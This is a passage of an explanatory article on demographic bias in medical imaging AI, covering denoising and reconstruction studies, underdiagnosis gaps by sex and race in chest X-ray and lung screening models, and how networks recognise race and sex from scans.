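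An earlier study of heart scans, *DEMIST* (Rahman, Yu and colleagues, 2023), found a similar problem in both men and women. It used SPECT, in which a camera maps blood flow in the heart muscle by detecting a radioactive tracer. The researchers simulated scans at 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the normal dose, inserted artificial areas of poor blood flow, and used a model observer to detect them. At the lowest dose, a denoiser trained only on pixel error raised SSIM from 0.77 to 0.85. But detection was generally no better than without denoising for either sex, and was sometimes worse.

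The mathematics of the model observer explains how this can happen. Its ability to detect a defect depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k^2}{\gamma_k}$$

Here α*ₖ* is how strongly the defect shows in one component of the image, and γ*ₖ* is the variance of the noise in that component. Halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts γ*ₖ* to a quarter, which quadruples the ratio if the defect's contrast stays the same. If the denoiser also halves the contrast, α*ₖ*² falls to a quarter and the ratio doesn't change. Rahman and colleagues found that the ordinary denoiser reduced both the noise and the defect's contrast.

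Rahman and colleagues' own denoiser, DEMIST, was also penalized during training for changing the image features that human vision is thought to use to find defects. Its SSIM at the lowest dose was 0.84, almost the same as the ordinary denoiser's. But DEMIST significantly improved detection over no denoising in both sexes at all three doses, and it beat the ordinary denoiser in five of the six combinations of sex and dose. The two denoisers therefore differed in how well they preserved signs of disease, despite their nearly equal SSIM. The study compared the methods within each sex and did not test whether women and men benefited equally.

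### What happened to the gaps between groups

The diagnostic models that Wohlrapp and colleagues used already made unequal errors across groups on the original images, and reconstruction changed those gaps by different amounts. The last column of the table covers the X-rays, with 36 comparisons for each attribute (12 findings times three reconstructors).

| Attribute | Mean EODD on originals | Median change after reconstruction | Significant X-ray changes (of 36) |
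|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.05 | +24% | 8, all wider gaps |
| Age | 0.17 | −2% | 12, of which 4 were wider gaps |
| Race | 0.07 | +3% | 0 |

The median increase of 24% in the sex gap would add 0.012 to the mean gap of 0.05. If the gap is a difference in the rate of missed disease, then among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the disease, the difference in missed cases would grow from 50 to 62. This is only an illustration, because a task with the median percentage change may not have an average gap. The standard deviation of the sex gap across tasks was 0.07, more than the mean, so a few tasks probably had large gaps and most had gaps below 0.05. The typical absolute change may well be smaller than 0.012.

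For some individual findings, the EODD shifted by about 0.05, roughly four times the shift in the illustration. A shift that large would double the average sex gap, from 50 extra missed cases to 100. Wohlrapp and colleagues call the overall effect modest but consider shifts of this size meaningful across a population.

The eight significant changes for sex are more than the about two expected by chance in 36 independent comparisons. But these comparisons are not independent, because they share patients and a diagnostic model.

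The EODD does not show which sex is worse off, which may help to explain why all eight gaps widened. Suppose the model detects a disease slightly more often in men, by 0.01, and reconstruction shifts the difference by 0.03. If the shift favours men, the gap grows to 0.04. If it favours women, the gap reverses direction but still grows, to 0.02. With an original gap of 0.17, as for age, the same shifts would give 0.20 and 0.14. Reconstruction that shifted errors towards one group or the other at random would therefore mostly widen the sex gap, but could widen or narrow the age gap, much as in the table. The significant results are evidence that reconstruction affected errors differently for men and women, but weaker evidence that it consistently disadvantaged one sex.

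The lack of significant results for race is only weak evidence that no racial group was affected. CheXpert has only 176 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, which leaves about 35 for the test set, so the error bars were very wide. When the researchers merged this group and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander patients into "Other", some changes became significant. Merging makes the statistics more stable but hides the results for these small groups. American Indian and Alaska Native patients make up less than 2% of the merged group, so even a severe loss of accuracy for them would barely change the group's overall accuracy.

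None of the changes on MRI was significant, for outlines or for classification. About 40 of the 100 or so test patients were women, so the study could have missed a change as large as those on X-rays.

The two generative models, the GAN and the diffusion model, did not widen the gaps more than the U-Net did. The median change in the gaps, ignoring direction, was 14.6% for the U-Net, 11.8% for the GAN and 11.5% for the diffusion model. Wohlrapp and colleagues suggest that the U-Net may have less capacity, but their GAN and diffusion model also contain U-Nets. The small difference may not be real, and if it is, the training method could equally be responsible.

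### Two attempts to reduce the sex gap

Wohlrapp and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the added bias. In both, they trained the reconstruction models further and left the diagnostic models unchanged.

The first method, reweighting, shows the network every combination of sex, age group and race equally often. CheXpert has 11,170 White men aged 62 or under but 27 American Indian or Alaska Native men in that age group, so each of the 27 has to appear about 400 times as often as each of the White men.

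The second method adds a penalty for unequal diagnostic errors to the usual reconstruction loss:

$$\text{loss} = \ell_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\big(\ell_{\text{diag}} + \text{EODD}^2\big)$$

The first term measures how far the reconstructed image is from the original, ℓ_diag measures the diagnostic model's errors on the reconstructed image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers smoothed the part in brackets over successive batches because a single batch has too few patients for a stable EODD. They also replaced yes-or-no predictions with gradual ones, because a prediction that jumps at a threshold doesn't show which small adjustment to the network would help.

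| | Original training | Reweighting | Equalised-odds penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in sex gap | +24.1% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| The same on a gap of 0.05 | +0.012 | +0.005 | +0.004 |
| PSNR, X-ray | – | +0.5% | −0.6% |
| PSNR, MRI | – | −0.8% | −7.3% |
| Diagnostic score, X-ray | – | +0.1% | 0.0% |
| Diagnostic score, MRI | – | −2.0% | −2.9% |

Both methods removed more than half of the added sex gap, with almost no loss of image quality on X-rays. On MRI, the penalty lowered PSNR by 7.3%, or about 2.6 dB from an average of 35 dB. It made the quality of tumour outlines more equal between groups for most combinations of attribute and reconstructor, but neither method had a consistent effect on tumour classification. The original sex gap was about 0.05, so removing all of the bias added by reconstruction would still leave most of the gap. Wohlrapp and colleagues therefore recommend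 correcting the diagnostic model first.

Reweighting may have worked for reasons other than balance. Women were already 45% of the CheXpert patients, so equal shares raised their weight only slightly. The further training may itself have helped, and the study doesn't test this because it compares the adjusted reconstructors with the original ones, not with reconstructors given the same amount of further training without reweighting.

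The way the researchers set up the penalty may have limited its effect. It used only the largest EODD across sex, age and race, and because the gap for sex was small, the largest would usually have been the one for age or race. The study's settings also made the gradual predictions very gradual. A diagnostic output of 0 counted as 0.16 of a positive prediction and an output of 1 as 0.84, so the penalty partly measured differences in average output instead of differences in errors. Raising λ brought little further improvement.

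### How realistic the test was

The simulated noise does not closely match the noise in a low-dose chest X-ray. Wohlrapp and colleagues treated each X-ray as if it were a CT slice, calculated its projections from many angles, and added noise to the projections. An ordinary chest X-ray is already a single projection, so its noise at low dose would have a different pattern.

The MRI data were also cleaner than raw data from a scanner. UCSF-PDGM supplies only finished images, so the researchers computed artificial k-space data from them. These data had one channel, no added noise and zero phase everywhere, whereas real k-space data come from several coils, contain measurement noise and produce an image with a phase (a direction as well as a strength) at each point. The networks also converted one image into another without the data-consistency step that many MRI reconstructions use to keep the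 image in agreement with the patient's measurements. The clean data probably made reconstruction easier than it would be in a hospital, while the missing step may have made it less faithful.

Low resolution could have hidden some of the harm. The X-ray classifier received images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each pixel covered roughly 1.5 to 2 mm of the chest. A radiologist sees far more detail. If reconstruction erased fine lines or tiny spots, the classifier's output might not have changed, because shrinking the image would have removed many of them anyway.

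Like the brain MRI study by Du and colleagues, this study had no conventional reconstruction for comparison, and it did not run the diagnostic models directly on the degraded images. The wider sex gap could therefore come from the missing data rather than the AI. The study also could not test for racial differences in MRI because UCSF-PDGM has no racial data.

### Tests with radiologists

Researchers can use diagnostic models to test thousands of images, but the models may respond to a reconstruction differently from people. Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret the images, are a more direct test, but few exist for brain MRI. Mai and colleagues found no study there that correlated a pixel score with radiologists' diagnoses of AI reconstructions. They describe one comparison of 66 patients who each had a two-minute scan with AI-assisted reconstruction and a ten-minute standard scan.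 Two radiologists reached the same main diagnosis from both scans in 65 cases. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan, which also used thicker slices.

In the most thorough recent reader study, *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) took raw scanner data from 120 patients in the Netherlands and removed part of it to imitate scans three and six times as fast. Eight experienced radiologists then looked for prostate cancer.

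| | Full scan | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, accelerated images alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, with other unaccelerated images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sharpness rating (1 to 4) | 2.85 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Overall quality rating (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The radiologists rated the AI images as slightly sharper than the full scans but found cancer slightly less well on them. The drop in AUROC was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But only 25 patients had clinically significant cancer, and the confidence interval for the change in AUROC at sixfold acceleration runs from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, so the study does not rule out a loss large enough to matter to patients. Radiologists also agreed with one another less on the sixfold images. All the patients were men, and the table of their characteristics does not include race, so the study cannot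 show whether any loss differs by sex or race.

Other recent studies mostly asked radiologists to judge the images. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training* (2026), one neuroradiologist rated scans of 80 stroke patients and another rated 21 of them. For how clearly brain structures showed, the first gave the twofold accelerated images an average score of 4.9 and the standard ones 4.8. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* went further and had two radiologists judge whether each scan was good enough for a definitive diagnosis or only for screening. But a radiologist who doesn't know that a lesion is missing from an image can still judge it fit for diagnosis.

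*Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (2025) reports that in brain MRI after tumour surgery, AI-reconstructed images occasionally changed an individual reader's view of whether some tumour remained. This happened on the weaker of two types of scanner, where the AI images took 42% less time. Specialists preferred the AI images.

The effect can also depend on who reads the images. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* (2026), radiologists looked for signs of stroke on CT images made with AI and with an older method. With the AI images, trainees' AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.888, while specialist neuroradiologists' AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.857. These changes were significant when the researchers pooled the readers in each group, but no individual reader's change was significant. If the same images can affect trainees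 and specialists in opposite ways, the steady accuracy and small change in the sex gap that Wohlrapp and colleagues found in diagnostic models may not hold for radiologists.

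## How large are the gaps in AI that reads medical images?

Diagnostic models can have different error rates for different groups of patients, even on images that no AI has reconstructed. In the experiment by Wohlrapp and colleagues, the mean equalised odds difference on the original images was 0.05 by sex and 0.07 by race. Researchers have measured such gaps far more often than gaps in reconstruction, sometimes on hundreds of thousands of images. The measured gaps range from no detectable difference to 30 percentage points, and the group for which the models perform worse varies between studies.

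### Sick patients labelled healthy

Much of this research follows *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), in which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues studied models that label sick patients as healthy. They consider this error, called underdiagnosis, potentially worse than mistaking one disease for another, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake. If a hospital uses AI to decide who needs attention first, a sick patient labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

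The researchers trained the same type of neural network on three public collections of chest X-rays, and then on all three together:

| Collection | Images | Patients | Women | Sex with more underdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | 65,079 | 48% | Women |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | 64,740 | 41% | Women |
| ChestX-ray14 (US National Institutes of Health, NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 44% | Men |
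| All three | 707,626 | 160,624 | 45% | Women |

(The paper gives 129,819 patients for the combined collection, which leaves out those from the NIH.)

Each collection has a "no finding" label for X-rays that show none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate of a group *s* is the share of its sick patients to whom the model gives this label:

$$\text{underdiagnosis rate}(s) = P(\text{model predicts "no finding"} \mid \text{group } s,\ \text{disease present})$$

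Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting points, averaged the results, and applied the same threshold to all patients. In the Boston collection, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The paper shows the rates in charts, but its text doesn't give the size of the gaps. Only the Boston collection had race data, and these were missing for about 100,000 X-rays of patients seen only in the emergency department.

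The researchers also checked for false alarms, where the model labels a healthy patient sick. The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, so the model was biased towards labelling them healthy. If it were simply less accurate for women, they would have more errors of both kinds. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the rate of missed disease, but it would also change the rate of false alarms, and the hospital would have to know each patient's group.

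A different measure reverses the result. Instead of starting with the sick patients, one can start with those labelled healthy and count how many are sick. By this measure, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the models favoured women over men. The cause is that the groups have different rates of disease, as an invented example with 1,000 women and 1,000 men shows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
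| Sick patients | 400 | 600 |
| Sick patients labelled healthy | 80 | 90 |
| Healthy patients labelled healthy | 420 | 260 |
| Chance that a sick patient is missed | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that a patient labelled healthy is sick | 16% | 26% |

Sick women are more likely to be missed than sick men, but men labelled healthy are more likely to be sick than women labelled healthy. When disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can equalize the share of sick people it misses, the share of people it labels healthy who are sick, and the false-alarm rate.

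The NIH collection was also an exception, because there the model missed disease more often in men and in people over 80. The result for people over 80 may be due to chance, as the relevant part of the test set had only 37 of their images. But unlike the other hospitals, the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers study, and its collection covers a different list of diseases. Critics have since questioned how much of the gap in the other collections comes from the models and how much from the data.

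### Women and men

A newer study, *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026), used X-rays from the same NIH source and found that a model trained to detect pneumonia performed worse for women. The model was trained with labels that experts had verified. The researchers tested it on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 of people with pneumonia and 250 of people without it for each sex. They then retrained it to try to reduce bias.

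| | Women, original model | Men, original model | Women, retrained model | Men, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.837 (0.804–0.868) | 0.882 (0.856–0.906) | 0.851 (0.818–0.882) | 0.878 (0.847–0.906) |
| Missed pneumonia, of 250 | 50 | 45 | 49 | 35 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 73 | 55 | 69 | 63 |

The original model produced 18 more false alarms for women than for men. The gap in the false-positive rate was 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 14.5), so its size is very uncertain. The gap in AUROC was 0.045 (0.002 to 0.091). The model missed about the same number of cases in each sex, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

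Half the people in this test had pneumonia, far more than in most clinics. If the error rates stayed the same but only 10% of each sex had it, the model would raise about 263 false alarms per 1,000 women and 198 per 1,000 men, but would miss 20 cases in the women and 18 in the men. Most of the harm to women would therefore come from unnecessary scans, antibiotics or hospital admissions.

The researchers retrained the network on batches of images that each contained equal numbers of women and men with and without pneumonia. They also added a branch that learned to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features, and adjusted those features to make the prediction harder. After retraining, the gap in false alarms shrank from 18 to 6, but the gap in missed cases grew from 5 to 14.

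Women gained little from the retraining, with four fewer false alarms and one fewer missed case. Men had ten fewer missed cases but eight more false alarms, which account for two thirds of the narrowing of the false-alarm gap. Overall, the retrained model called 18 more of the men's X-rays pneumonia and three fewer of the women's. Whether that is fairer depends on how the model is used. A hospital that uses it to find urgent cases would care most about missed pneumonia, and the gap between the sexes in missed cases has widened.

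Haupt and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. The AUROC gap was 0.027 with balanced batches alone, 0.003 with the added branch alone, and 0.026 with both. The interval around the 0.003 gap runs from −0.044 to 0.049, so 1,000 X-rays are too few to establish which version is best.

The mix of patients in a test set can hide a small gap between women and men. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, a network trained on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.87 for "no finding" in both sexes, with intervals from 0.86 to 0.88. After the researchers resampled the test set to make the groups more comparable, the same network's AUROC was 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men. Even when the AUROC is equal, underdiagnosis rates can differ at a shared threshold.

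Some models do worse for men. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* reports a lower AUROC for men than for women in detecting COVID-19. Lung cancer screening, in which heavy smokers have regular low-dose CT scans, provides a more detailed example. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 5,911 scans from 3,492 people in a large American trial, and 581 of the scans counted as malignant.

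The three models use different information. Sybil, a neural network, uses the whole scan. Venkadesh21, also a neural network, uses only a small block of tissue around each lung nodule, or lump, that people have marked beforehand. PanCan2b is a formula that combines facts such as the patient's age and sex with the nodule's size and type. The table gives each model's sensitivity at the threshold where it correctly classifies 90% of all the people without cancer.

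| Model | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | 0.88 (0.86–0.90) | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) |
| Venkadesh21 | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.71 (0.65–0.76) | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| PanCan2b | 0.78 (0.75–0.81) | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.33 (0.28–0.38) |

At this threshold, Sybil would miss 34 of every 100 cancers in women and 47 of every 100 in men. The gap remained when Gaur and colleagues compared women and men with similar smoking histories, jobs or past illnesses. It shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they compared people of similar height. But 76% of the men and only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches (173 cm), so this comparison had few tall women and relatively few short men.

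The same one-year score from Sybil had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes in 10,573 screening scans of ordinary patients at two Boston hospitals, although the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a gap of about 0.06. The sexes differed more when Sybil predicted cancer within six years, with an AUROC of 0.88 for women and 0.79 for men.

PanCan2b has a different kind of gap, which is built into its formula. It ranks patients about equally well within each sex, but it finds a larger share of the cancers in women and also gives them more false alarms. The formula adds 0.6011 to the logarithm of the odds of cancer for every woman, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8, because women in the original Canadian data had a higher risk than otherwise similar men. A man with a calculated risk of 10% is below the 16.5% threshold used in this comparison, while a woman with the same nodule and history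 has a calculated risk of 17% and is just above it. If women like her do have the higher risk, removing the adjustment to equalise the sexes would make the formula less accurate.

### Black and White patients

The largest racial gap comes from the same lung-screening data. This table uses the same threshold as the one for women and men:

| Model | AUROC, Black | AUROC, White | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, White |
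|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh21 | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 0.39 (0.21–0.59) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) |
| Sybil | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) | 0.84 (0.83–0.86) | 0.43 (0.24–0.63) | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) |
| PanCan2b | 0.75 (0.65–0.83) | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.36 (0.18–0.56) | 0.38 (0.34–0.42) |

The Venkadesh21 model found 39% of the cancers in Black participants and 69% of those in White participants. (The paper's abstract gives the lower limit of the interval for the first figure as 0.23 instead of 0.21.) A gap of 30 percentage points would be serious in any screening programme, but only 28 of the malignant scans came from Black participants. The model flagged 11 of them, about eight fewer than it would have flagged at the rate for White participants. Some people in the trial had more than one scan, so the 28 scans may come from fewer people, and the uncertainty may be greater than the interval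 indicates.

The small sample also makes it hard to rule out a racial gap in the other two models. Sybil's sensitivity was 16 points lower for Black participants, but Gaur and colleagues write that they saw no such racial disparity with it because its intervals overlap. The data are compatible both with no gap and with one as large as that of Venkadesh21.

The gap in Venkadesh21 also depends heavily on the threshold:

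| Threshold for a positive result | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.222 (90% specificity overall) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.060 (an international trial's cut-off for moderate risk) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.049 (90% sensitivity overall) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

At the two lower thresholds, the intervals for the two groups overlap. Screening programmes that want to miss few cancers would choose a low threshold, so the gap of 30 points may overstate the harm in practice. At all three thresholds, Black participants had somewhat fewer false alarms as well as more missed cancers, although those differences were not clear-cut. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same combination in chest X-rays. This pattern suggests that part of the problem is lower scores for Black participants in general.

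The figures can change considerably when participants are divided further. Among people who had been diagnosed with high blood pressure, the AUROC of Venkadesh21 was 0.73 for Black participants and 0.87 for White participants. Among those without the diagnosis, it was 0.93 for Black participants and 0.90 for White participants. This pattern could well be due to chance, because no obvious mechanism links blood pressure to how a nodule looks, and the first comparison includes only 16 malignant scans from Black participants.

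In a smaller but more tightly controlled study, the racial gap nearly disappeared. Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, examined models that outline the prostate for radiotherapy planning. They used scans of 32 Black and 32 White men from one London hospital trust, all taken on the same type of scanner. They paired each Black patient with a White patient of similar age and prostate size. Matching by size matters because prostate size affects the Dice score.

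The researchers trained five versions of the model on 24 patients each, with the share of Black patients rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Only the version trained entirely on White patients had a significant gap in Dice score (p = 0.03), and it produced better outlines for White patients. In a regression that adjusted for age, body mass index, prostate size and other factors, race accounted for a difference of 0.04. Across the five versions, the gap narrowed by about 0.006 for every 25-point increase in the share of Black patients. Both groups had their best results on most measures with the evenly mixed training set.

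These effects are small on a scale from 0 to 1. One significant result in five exploratory tests, with no correction for multiple testing, is weak evidence by itself. The steady change with the training mix is more persuasive, because chance is less likely to produce an orderly trend. However, a model trained on 24 patients is unusually sensitive to which patients are included.

Alqarni and colleagues also trained a model on 385 scans from public collections that do not record race, and tested it on the same 64 men. The median Dice score was 0.87 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The model scored slightly higher for Black patients on a related measure that compares only the surfaces of the two outlines, at 0.96 against 0.94 (p = 0.02). With 32 men in each group, a small gap in either direction is still possible, but a large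 one is unlikely.

The chest X-ray network in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* had nearly the same AUROC for "no finding" in three racial groups: 0.88 (0.87–0.90) in Black patients, 0.88 (0.86–0.89) in Asian patients and 0.87 (0.86–0.88) in White patients.

### Larger models and radiologists

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large dataset that can be adapted to many tasks. More varied training data might make the results more equal. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, tested this with a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They built three classifiers on its output and compared them with an ordinary network trained on CheXpert.

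The test set had 38,240 X-rays of Asian, Black and White patients. The researchers resampled it so that differences in age and disease rates between the groups would not affect the comparison. They scored each model by Youden's *J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for a perfect model. They measured *J* at a threshold that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%.

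With the foundation model, the *J* score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across all groups. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These drops are relative to that average, so if the average *J* were 0.60, a drop of 11% would bring it to about 0.53. At the same false alarm rate, the model would then miss about seven more cases in every 100 Black patients with the condition.

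The ordinary network had smaller gaps and was more accurate overall, so the larger training collection improved neither fairness nor accuracy here. But the comparison was not quite even, because Glocker and colleagues could adjust every layer of the ordinary network to suit CheXpert, while the foundation model's owner let them use only its output. Adjusting the whole foundation model might have narrowed the gaps, but they could not test that.

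Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so they need no separate disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. It also measured the same gaps in radiologists' readings, which most studies don't do.

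One comparison of CheXzero with radiologists used 666 CheXpert X-rays that three radiologists had read independently. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings. But for all three, the rate of missed disease differed more between patient groups with CheXzero than with the radiologists, and the largest gaps tended to be between White men and Black women. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with this model could therefore keep its overall accuracy and still treat patients less equally.

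The evidence for that comparison is weaker than its p-values suggest. One is as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but 666 X-rays could not plausibly establish a difference between groups with that much certainty. The researchers estimated the gaps by resampling the data 1,000 times, and the test probably compared those resampled estimates. If so, more resampling would shrink the p-value without adding any patients. If Black patients are as rare in this test set as in CheXpert as a whole, only about 36 of the X-rays are of Black patients, and even fewer show any one disease. The researchers also averaged across the three radiologists, which evens out some of their individual errors and may make the human gap look smaller.

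On the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero missed disease more often in women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. The pattern from 2021 therefore also occurs in a model trained without disease labels. This result doesn't confirm the pattern in new patients, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used the same collection.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 48 findings in 39,053 X-rays from Spain. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48. The largest difference, for multiple nodules, was 24.1 points, with a reported interval of 22.5 to 26.0.

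That interval is far too narrow for a finding with only 102 cases. Suppose 51 of them were women and 51 were men, and the model missed about 30% overall. The standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{51} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{51}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 18 points on either side. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce an average difference of about 7 points for a finding this rare. Some of the 31 differences are therefore likely to be noise, and the largest of 48 will almost always exaggerate the true gap. The more common findings give better evidence, because the same calculation with 1,000 cases yields a standard error of only 3 points.

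### Task, dataset and threshold

The gap in diagnostic AI varies with the task, the patients and the threshold, so no single figure can describe it. On X-rays from the same NIH hospital, AI missed more disease in men when the task was to recognise any of a list of diseases, and raised more false alarms in women when the task was to recognise pneumonia. Sybil's one-year score favoured women among trial participants but neither sex among hospital patients. Changing the threshold cut the racial gap in Venkadesh21 from 30 points to 8 on the same scans.

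The make-up of the training data doesn't reliably predict which group a model will do worse for. Men supplied 57% of the training X-rays for the pneumonia model, which did worse for women, and about 58% of the data for Sybil, which did worse for men. A hospital can't infer the gap in its own patients from a published figure or the make-up of the training set, so it has to measure the errors in those patients at the threshold it will use.

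## Can AI tell a patient's race or sex from a scan, and does it rely on it?

AI can predict a patient's self-reported race from many kinds of scan, which radiologists generally can't do, and it can predict recorded sex from a chest X-ray almost without error. A diagnostic model could therefore use race or sex as a shortcut, though these abilities don't prove that it treats patients differently. For example, if a disease is less common among Black patients in the training data, the model might learn to give Black patients lower scores for it, whatever their X-rays show.

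Researchers have to establish separately whether a network can recognize race, whether it encodes race, and whether it relies on race. It is well established that a network trained to predict race from an image can do so (recognition). Networks trained only to find disease commonly compute internal features that reveal race (encoding), but this is weak evidence that they use race in diagnosis. A network relies on race if its diagnosis would change when the traces of race in the image changed and the signs of disease stayed the same (reliance), and direct evidence of this is scarce.

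### Recognising race and sex

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks chose among Asian, Black and White for chest X-rays, and between Black and White for other scans. The table gives their AUROC on images from the collection used for training and from other collections.

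| Scan | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT (whole scan) | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 or 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | – |
| Mammogram (whole examination) | 0.81 | – |

The paper reports two different values for the neck and the hand. The chest X-ray results are the most reliable because they come from about 209,000 patients at three institutions. The hand dataset had only 691 people, with a fifth of them in the test set.

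Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. For each suspected cause, they measured either how well it predicted race by itself or how well the network predicted race after they removed that cause or held it roughly constant.

| Suspected cause | Race predicted from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body size | X-rays of people with similar body mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
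| Disease | Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays with no finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped (Black patients) | 0.96 and 0.945 |
| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density | Density and age | 0.61 |
| Several at once | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these comes close to explaining the networks' performance. Neither does image resolution, since the AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more and was still better than chance at 4 × 4. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. The networks even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Noise and blur did reduce performance, with the AUROC falling to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy images and between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones.

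These tests rule out some simple body measurements as the explanation more convincingly than they rule out physical differences in general. Body mass index, for example, does not capture where fat and muscle lie. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the brightest areas may have left some bone visible. One of their results also suggests that disease may matter more than the rest of the table implies. A network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUROC of only 0.75, though a smaller training set could be part of the reason, since balancing data usually means discarding some of it.

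AI may recognise race partly from how hospitals take X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024), cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), reports that acquisition settings affect how AI recognises race and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. Suppose a hospital uses a portable machine for patients too ill to stand, and one racial group more often arrives very ill. The portable machine's images look different, so a network could predict race better than chance by recognising the machine.

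Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients of all races in the same way. They found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital could still recognize race. The machine is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but staff can use different settings on the same machine. The two studies are compatible if both the body and the settings carry information about race.

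Sex is easier to recognise. In *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), a network predicted it from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.992. In their 2025 study of the CheXzero model, Yang and colleagues asked three experienced radiologists to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The model's features contained more of this information than the radiologists could extract from the images.

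### Encoding without reliance

Most of a diagnostic network's layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer weights the features and adds them up to produce a score for the disease. To test whether the features also encode race, researchers freeze the earlier layers and train a new final layer to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues used this test and found that they could predict race from the features of disease models. They concluded that such models risk using race in their decisions.

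*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* explains why the test cannot establish that. An invented example with two features shows the problem:

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Feature 1 minus feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick woman | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Sick man | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Healthy woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

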